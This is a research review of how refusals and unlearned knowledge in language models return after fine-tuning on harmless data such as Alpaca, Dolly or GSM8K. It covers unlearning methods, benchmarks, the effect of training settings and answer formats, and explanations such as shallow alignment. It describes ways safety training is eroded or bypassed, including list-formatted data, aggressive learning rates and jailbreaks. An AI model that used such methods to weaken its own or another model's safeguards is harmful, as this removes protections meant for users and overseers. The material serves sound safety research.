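# Restoration of Removed Behaviors by Fine-Tuning on Benign or Unrelated Data

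## What does it mean to remove a behavior from a language model?

A behavior that training has removed from a language model can return, at least in part, when somebody later trains the model on harmless material, such as mathematics exercises or general instructions. Researchers have reported this both for models trained to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and for models trained to stop stating certain facts. This is puzzling because the new material does not seem to contain what came back.

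### How a model gets its behavior

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights get most of their content from pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights step by step to make the actual next token more probable. Models can memorize some of this text and reproduce it later. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers and the Harry Potter novels as examples.

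Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, in much the same way as before, on a smaller dataset. It usually changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does, so side effects are likely.

Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model decline harmful requests. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use, and point out that adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks") get around it. These prompts can work because the model still has the harmful knowledge, and safety training mostly changes whether it uses that knowledge on request.

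Unlearning is more ambitious. Ideally, it produces a model that behaves as if it had never trained on a chosen set of data, called the forget set. The developer often also chooses a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would achieve the ideal result, but few can afford it, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model to approximate that result. Privacy law and copyright motivated early work on unlearning, and concern about dangerous knowledge became a motive later. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unwanted behavior should ideally stay absent even after small amounts of fine-tuning, but warns that methods often fail to be robust.

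### How the main unlearning methods work

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(y|x)\right]$$

so that each forget-set answer becomes less and less probable. If training on these examples moved the weights one way, the reasoning goes, pushing the other way should roughly undo it.

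This loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show with a toy classifier that the gradient on an example stays the same size even after the model has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep changing at a steady rate. In their experiments with language models, the model's general ability soon falls to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. A common remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024) use this combination, which they call gradient difference, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

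Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' own repair. Preference training normally works from pairs of answers to one prompt, and makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less. NPO drops the better answer and treats the forget-set text as the worse one. Write r for the probability of that text under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is then

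$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

with β a positive constant. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the answer has become a hundred times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the push has nearly stopped. Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide toward collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. As β goes to zero the two methods coincide.

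Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, leaves the output alone and works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. At a chosen layer, write h(t) for the activations at token t and h₀(t) for those of the original model. RMU minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

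where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push, and α weighs the two aims. On forget-set text the layer comes to emit a large, meaningless vector, which later layers have difficulty processing. On other text it should behave as before. The training changes only three layers. Li and colleagues drew their forget set from biology papers and from computer-security documents on GitHub. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia, because RMU worked better when the two sets differed in kind; with retain text too close to the forget set, they explain, the model could relearn what it was supposed to lose.

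Gradient ascent and NPO score the model's output, and RMU scores the activations at one layer. None of these losses measures whether information has left the weights, so training can improve the score with a change that leaves the facts in place but keeps the model from retrieving them. Experiments are needed to determine whether training actually produces such changes.

### Lost refusals and returning facts

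"Restoration" covers two rather different events. In one, a model that could explain how to make a poison before its safety training now declines to do so. If fine-tuning on cooking recipes weakens its refusals, its earlier tendency to comply reappears. The fine-tuning doesn't need to restore the model's knowledge of chemistry, because no one had tried to remove it.

A model that has unlearned an obscure author's name might produce it again after fine-tuning on the same cooking recipes. The recipes don't contain the name, so it must have come from somewhere else.

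Refusing is a broad tendency that applies to thousands of requests, and harmless data could plausibly weaken it by accident, for instance because every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer. Such data is very unlikely to teach a model a particular name by accident. The loss of refusals is therefore evidence that safety training is easy to override, but only weak evidence about whether unlearning can delete a fact, which the return of an unlearned fact tests directly.

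Unlearning and refusal training sometimes overlap. Some unlearning methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, which is a form of refusal. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) raises the question of how an evaluator could tell that information about a person is gone if the model always abstains when asked about that person.

### Release and reteaching

Restoration is more surprising the less the training data resemble the removed content. It is unsurprising when a model relearns removed content by training on that same content. Benign relearning means recovery from other text, either related text, which shares a subject with the removed content but does not contain it, or unrelated text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, describe a series of increasingly distant texts for a model that has unlearned Harry Potter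 trivia: descriptive passages about Harry Potter, general writing about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" filler text. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) makes the same distinction in its experiments between target examples and general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection.

Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on most of them, and test it on the rest. The retraining data do not contain the tested facts, but they come from the forget set, so they are not benign in the usual sense.

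When fine-tuning restores a removed behavior, the model may have learned it again from the new data, or the removal may have only made it inaccessible. Suppose a library wants to get rid of an atlas. The staff may burn it, or they may remove its card from the catalogue and leave the book in the basement. In either case, readers can't borrow it. A month later a delivery of books arrives, and afterwards readers can borrow the atlas again. If the delivery contained a copy, we can't tell whether the staff burned the original. If the delivery contained only cookery books, and someone put the basement in order while shelving them, the original must still have been there.

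In reteaching, the fine-tuning data supply the restored content, whereas in release, the content was still in the weights and the new data only made it accessible. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports what looks like release in a network small and simple enough for researchers to identify each learned clause in the weights. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring it back, and the weights moved mostly back along the path they had taken during the erasure. Researchers cannot inspect large language models this directly, so they have to argue for release or reteaching from the choice of fine-tuning data.

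When the training data are the removed content itself, both readings predict recovery, and only its speed could tell them apart. Researchers do measure speed, as the number of steps or examples that recovery takes, but Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for it, because nobody knows how many steps would be suspiciously few and some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow. When the data are unrelated, reteaching predicts that the facts stay lost, because the data carry almost no information about them (Deeb and Roger state this condition in terms of mutual information), whereas release allows them to return. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) relies on this reasoning when it tests unlearned models mainly with small or unrelated datasets, from which a model could not learn new hazardous abilities.

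If a fact returns after unrelated training, that is good evidence that it was still in the model. A fact's failure to return is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the training may not have affected the part of the model that stored it.

A positive result needs a control, since a model might guess the answer or the data might contain an unnoticed hint. The natural control is a reference model that never learned the removed content and receives the same fine-tuning. If the reference model improves just as much, the improvement is not evidence of release. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses a retrained model in this way, though its experiments are on models of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), not language models.

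### The tests

Most of the evidence about dangerous knowledge comes from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues filtered out the most sensitive material, so the questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, and contain no recipes. The model's answer is the letter from A to D that it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25%.

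A WMDP score means little without a second score for general knowledge. MMLU usually provides it, with multiple-choice questions from elementary mathematics to law. *ICCU* (2026) puts its size at 57 subjects and roughly 14,000 test questions. Li and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in percent, before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
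| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This looks like precise removal, although within MMLU the scores for virology and computer security dropped a good deal. Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answers from the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They nevertheless conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it alters only three layers. Deeb and Roger add that probing activations can miss knowledge stored in the weights, and that handwritten jailbreaks have worked on RMU models.

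The second score also helps distinguish selective forgetting from general damage, since a model badly damaged by training will score near 25% on WMDP too. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), gradient ascent brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing but also cut MMLU substantially, which suggests damage more than selective forgetting. Later fine-tuning can repair some of this damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports one case in which fine-tuning Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent repaired the model in general but did not restore the targeted knowledge. Someone who looked only at the forget score could mistake that repair for the release of the targeted knowledge.

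TOFU gives researchers more control over where a model learned the facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then has it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these people do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining, and the researcher can make a true reference model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors. However, the model learns these facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge.

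GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics word problems. It can serve as harmless training data unrelated to poisons or invented novelists, and as a check that a model can still reason.

To measure refusals, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it declines. The simplest scoring method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts any reply without one as compliance, even if the reply is incoherent. Other benchmarks therefore use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade whether each reply would help with the harmful request. The two methods can give different scores for the same model, especially when fine-tuning has damaged its ability to answer any request.

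## How much safety behavior is lost after fine-tuning on harmless data?

After fine-tuning on harmless data, some safety-trained models answer hardly any more harmful requests than before, while others answer more than 80% of them. Training settings account for much of this variation, and the choice of harmless data for some of it. The measured loss also depends on the scoring method, because a model that has stopped refusing doesn't always produce anything harmful.

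### The first measurements

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, similar public datasets that a business might use for ordinary reasons. One model was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune by uploading a dataset, though it kept the weights private. Qi and colleagues also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images.

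The outcome of fine-tuning depends on its settings. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step, the batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 for one epoch with the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let them choose only the number of epochs.

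To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with a 5. These are the rates in percent before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | LLaVA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 31.8 | 4.5 → 23.9 | not tested |
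| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 → 16.1 | 0.6 → 12.1 | 0.0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates differ between columns because each dataset has its own system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation). Qi and colleagues used the same prompt for each dataset before and after fine-tuning, so the prompts can't explain the increases.

Before training on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave an answer with the top harm score to one of 330 requests. After training, it did so for 53, or about 16%. Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples instead raised the share of top-score answers to 80.0% for Llama-2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

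Qi and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning settings on Alpaca. A higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵) and smaller batches (16 to 64 examples) generally led to more harmful answers. They suggest this may be because the updates were larger and less stable. Training for more epochs did not reliably increase harmful answers. They think this is because a model that fits its training examples too closely gets worse at answering other requests, including harmful ones.

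Fine-tuning weakened safety behavior more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with each of the harmless datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining text may have differed between categories, but they don't decide between the two explanations. An average over all categories could therefore make a fine-tuned model look acceptable even if it now readily helps with fraud.

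Mixing safe answers to harmful requests into the training data helped only partly. Adding 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, which is about four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Most of the loss can happen in the first few training steps. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on two narrower tasks, writing database queries and summarizing chat conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 1.5% of harmful requests. Training on the database task raised this to 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% after more than 600. Training on the summaries raised it to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase came within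 the first ten steps, so keeping a fine-tuning job short offers little protection.

### Newer models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment to see how much chance affects the result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions from both datasets. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds, which control arbitrary details of a training run, and saved the model after each of five epochs. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Its harmfulness score is the fraction of requests that a model fulfills, as judged by a separate model.

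Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination, and with more epochs the score either kept rising or stayed at the higher level. But scores also varied between runs that should have been equivalent. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fraser and colleagues also gave the same model the same requests five times, with some randomness in its word choice, as is usual in practice. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals. When asked for an attack on Asian students, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote the attack on another.

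These increases may not come entirely from lost refusals. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to downloads with the names that Meta and Mistral AI use for versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions.

There is no such doubt about the models in a study from September 2026. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' work, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

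$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. The constant α scales the correction. Guo and colleagues used r = 32. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many, and its correction can affect the output along at most 32 directions.

The results are percentages averaged over two seeds. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gives an idea of how much else the training damaged.

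| Training on Alpaca | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples made both Llama and Qwen comply with most of the harmful requests. This took just 25 steps (five epochs at a batch size of 20). Dolly had a similar effect, after which Llama complied with 66.9% of the requests and Qwen with 73.6%. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples caused no measurable loss of safety, a difference that Guo and colleagues attribute to the geometry of weights near the model's output. But LoRA's protection weakened with more data, much more for Llama than for Qwen.

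More safety training beforehand did not reliably prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained extra versions of both models on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples, after which they complied with none of the test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama version with 256 safety examples complied with 85.7%, which is worse than the ordinary model, and the one with 10,000 complied with 59.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a perfect refusal score will keep refusing after fine-tuning.

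Other recent measurements found much smaller losses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three models on ordinary Alpaca examples and had a judge grade their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average was 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Averages on two other benchmarks were somewhat higher, up to 1.69. When the training data was explicitly harmful, the AdvBench averages were around 4.6 or 4.7.

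Both studies trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on versions of Alpaca, so neither the model nor the topic of the data can explain why one found a collapse and the other almost no change. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used LoRA in at least some of their experiments. In one of these, the model's average on AdvBench was 1.01 before training on ordinary examples and 1.00 after, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' LoRA result for 100 examples.

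LoRA does not reliably preserve safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on the math problems in GSM8K, although less than after training on harmful data. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), three models that accept audio input went from single-digit rates of harmful compliance to as much as 87.12%. The worst cases came from harmless data that the researchers had selected for its similarity to harmful material, so that figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user should expect.

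There is less evidence for commercial models that only the provider can inspect. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca, and its harmfulness score went down. The training log mentioned a safety evaluation, and they suspect that OpenAI had added protections during fine-tuning or when the model answers. The result doesn't show how the model would respond to fine-tuning on harmless data without any such protections. The results for open models also don't settle what happens in much larger models. Guo and colleagues, whose models have 7 and 8 billion weights, leave that question open.

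### How large is the loss under careful settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the reported damage to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation means adding up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, which works much like a larger batch and makes each update less erratic.

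With the initial fine-tuning settings, the model answered 15.96% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase. The best settings reduced this to 4.62%. Smaller learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all lowered the rate.

Kim and colleagues tested whether lower learning rates preserve refusals only because the model learns less. They trained for more epochs at the lower rates and measured usefulness with MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers to general instructions from 1 to 10. In one comparison, longer training at a lower rate reduced unsafe answers from 15.56% to 8.56%, while usefulness stayed the same or improved slightly. At the higher rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of unsafe answers rose early, and more epochs did not bring it down.

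They reduced the loss further by averaging the weights over the course of training. Write θ(t) for the weights after step t. Alongside normal training, the program keeps a second set of weights and updates it by

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}(t) = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}}(t-1) + (1-\eta)\,\theta(t)$$

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. If the average starts at the original model, the original weights still have a share of ηᵗ in it after t steps. With η = 0.99, for example, they would make up about 37% of the average after 100 steps. Averaging thus keeps the final model closer to the one that went through safety training. It brought the share of unsafe answers down to about 2.7% without any safety data.

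The drop from 4.62% to 2.7% with averaging is small enough that different random seeds could plausibly produce it. The reported percentages fit a test of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, and on a test of that size the drop is about ten answers. The reduction from about 16% to under 5% is more convincing.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that a careful developer would probably see a smaller loss than the 2026 figures show. For full fine-tuning on harmless data, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20. Qi and colleagues had already described that learning rate as aggressive, and Kim and colleagues found that it did lasting damage to Llama-2. The fall to 75.4% is therefore best read as what can happen with plausible but rough settings. Guo and colleagues did not try a lower rate in their full fine-tuning runs, so it is uncertain how much smaller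 the loss would be.

Officially recommended fine-tuning settings may not be cautious enough to preserve safety behavior. Qi and colleagues used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2 and still measured rates of 12.1% to 18.8%. The right settings also depend on the model. For Llama-3.2-1B, Kim and colleagues tried learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below those they used for Llama-2. A developer would need to measure refusals while choosing the settings.

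### Which harmless data do more damage?

Neither Alpaca nor Dolly is consistently more harmful to safety. Qi and colleagues found Alpaca worse for both models they tested, while Guo and colleagues found Alpaca worse for Llama and Dolly worse for Qwen. Some datasets seem to be much safer than either. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from Orca, another set of general instructions, and found no unsafe answers. With 50,000 examples, the share of unsafe answers was 0.19%, compared with 18.46% for a similar amount of Alpaca. The Orca models also scored slightly higher for usefulness, so they had not stayed safe by failing to learn. Orca resembles safety data more than the other datasets do, but the similarity was so low for all of them that Kim and colleagues doubt it explains the result.

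The form of the answers in the fine-tuning data can greatly affect how much safety behavior is lost. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. They counted an answer as harmful if GPT-3.5 gave it the top score of 5, and averaged the results over five runs. After fine-tuning on random examples, the model gave harmful answers to 13.0% of requests. The rate was 39.4% with examples that ask for a list, such as "Suggest 3 ideas for...", and 56.3% with examples that involve calculations or unit conversions.

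List requests might differ from other requests in topic as well as form, so He and colleagues tested the format alone. They took 100 random examples and rewrote only the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning. The share of harmful answers after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The rewritten answers contain practically the same information as the originals, none of it about crime or weapons, so the increase must have come from the format. He and colleagues suggest that such examples may make answers less likely to begin with an apology and more likely to begin with something like "1. The first step is".

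Fine-tuning on math problems from outside Alpaca also weakened safety behavior. After fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 41.0% of requests, while its math accuracy rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%. The harmful-answer rate had a standard deviation of 17.5 points across five runs, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a tutoring model that a school fine-tuned on word problems could lose a good part of its safety training while improving only slightly at arithmetic.

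Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages safety only when the data contains new content. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness scores were much lower than when it was trained on the datasets' answers. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the original, but with more training it became slightly less safe than the original. Both versions used the same questions and training procedure, so most of the damage must come from answers that differ from what the model would have written.

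Wang and colleagues found that the harm from fine-tuning depends on whether training shifts the model from refusing to answering, as well as on the content of the data. An ordinary content filter could therefore pass a dataset that severely weakens refusals.

Selecting the data carefully reduces the loss of safety behavior but doesn't prevent it, at least when the training settings are rough. Guo and colleagues picked 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. After full fine-tuning on these examples, 52.7% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers were still harmful, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples.

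### Do these scores show real harm?

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives useful help with crimes. The drop might be noise, the model might be refusing in words that the scoring program doesn't recognize, or its answers might be too garbled to be useful.

Noise is a poor explanation for the large effects. When a model gives harmful answers to 16.1% of 330 requests, the usual 95% margin of error from the choice of requests is

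$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.161 \times 0.839}{330}} \approx 0.04$$

or four percentage points, and Llama-2 had started at 0.3%. Differences between training runs add to this. But even the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds is small next to a jump from 6.2% to 75.4%. Noise is a serious problem for smaller differences. He and colleagues' result for random Alpaca examples, 13.0%, has a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs. Someone who trained one model with a new defense and one without could easily mistake luck for an improvement of several points.

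The size of the reported loss also depends on the scoring method. He and colleagues scored the same models both by checking answers for stock refusal phrases and by having GPT-3.5 rate how harmful the answers were. After training on all of Alpaca, 43.6% of answers contained no refusal phrase, and GPT-3.5 gave 34.6% the top harm score. For Dolly, the figures were 60.7% and 44.8%. Before fine-tuning, no answers received the top score. Part of the gap between the two measures comes from answers that GPT-3.5 scored between 2 and 4, some of which may also be harmful.

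The gap can be much wider. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments with data that weaken refusals, 94% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. Kim and colleagues' figures of 15.96% and 4.62% come from counting refusal phrases, so the shares of seriously harmful answers were probably lower.

Garbled output is a concern in some experiments. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score to 28.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, but the judge still rated 71.2% of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe. A model this degraded may be willing to explain how to make a poison, but there is little reason to trust its explanation.

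In the same study, the model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, but its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Qwen complied with 63.6% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples and lost less than five points on MMLU. Both models kept most of their measured knowledge, so general damage is not a good explanation for these lost refusals.

Damage can also make a model look safer, because a judge will give garbled answers low harm scores. Qi and colleagues suspected that extra epochs could keep the harmfulness rate from rising for this reason. Counting refusal phrases has the opposite error and makes a damaged model look less safe, so it helps to report both measures along with a test of general ability.

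Fraser and colleagues also measured the toxicity of non-refusing answers to hate-speech requests, using Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. In Mistral, fine-tuning raised both the average and the maximum toxicity. In Llama, average toxicity changed much less, although the model fulfilled more requests. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, Mistral listed actual insults, while the fine-tuned Llama wrote a sentence predicting economic disaster, which the SORRY-Bench evaluator counted as fulfilling the request.

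The evaluator for SORRY-Bench agreed with human annotators fairly well in the benchmark's original tests (81% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), but it can misjudge an individual answer, as the dinner example shows. Judge models are also limited on technical requests, because they can detect that an answer looks like instructions for a cyberattack but don't run the code. Fraser and colleagues ask whether incomplete attack code should count as harm at all, and these refusal scores can't be used to settle that. The scores are good evidence that a model has become more likely to answer, but much weaker evidence that its answers would work.

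## What changes inside a model when its refusals weaken?

Researchers have proposed several explanations of why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. One is that further training weakens a habit that safety training added, in which case the model could drift toward any less safe state, not necessarily an earlier one. Another is that the model tends to return to its state before safety training, and new data only has to disturb it for that to happen. The model gives more harmful answers in both cases, so researchers can't tell them apart by a refusal score and have to examine the model's probabilities, weights and activations instead.

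### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety training may change little more than how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* calls this shallow safety alignment. In its tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then took models that had only been through pretraining and forced their answers to begin with a refusal. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

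| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Models without safety training looked almost safe when their responses began with a few words of refusal, such as "I cannot". This is probably because people who write those words in pretraining text seldom go on to do what they were asked. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

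To check whether it does so in practice, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its pretrained version at every position of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as they diverge. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for a safety-trained model, it often carried on. The share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

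The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People rarely write example answers that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning grades only the model's own answers, so once those all begin with a refusal, the model is almost never trained on the later part of a harmful answer.

Large gradients at the first tokens of an answer would explain why a few fine-tuning steps are enough to weaken refusals. The gradient at a token is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples produced the largest loss and gradients at the first tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. A modified training objective that limits how much the model's predictions for the first tokens can change reduced the damage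 from such attacks.

Those examples were harmful, however, and the explanation is less direct for harmless data. A safety-trained model already gives a helpful opening a high probability after a harmless request, so the gradient there should not be unusually large. The explanation therefore works for harmless data only if a change in how the model opens harmless answers carries over to harmful requests. The numbered-list experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this assumption.

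On the shallow alignment account, fine-tuning erodes the habit of refusing that safety training added. The account doesn't assume that anything pulls the model back toward its earlier state. The model's earlier tendency to comply reappears because safety training barely changed the answer beyond its first few tokens.

### A pull back toward pretraining

Elasticity is the idea that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the distribution it learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea with an argument about data compression. An ideal compression program that uses a model's predictions encodes each token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a lower prediction loss means a smaller compressed file.

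The argument depends on there being far more pretraining text than safety data. Suppose a model has learned from a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a million tokens of safety examples. If it predicts the pretraining text worse by only 0.01 bits per token, the compressed training data grows by 10 billion bits. If it predicts the safety examples worse by 10 bits per token, the compressed data grows by only 10 million bits. So when fitting new data makes the model predict some of its earlier data worse, losing accuracy on the safety examples adds a thousand times less to the total.

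The weakness of this reasoning is that fine-tuning on Alpaca never computes that total, because the loss covers only the new examples and not the pretraining text or the safety data. The argument describes an efficient compromise, but it takes experiments to show that gradient descent moves toward it.

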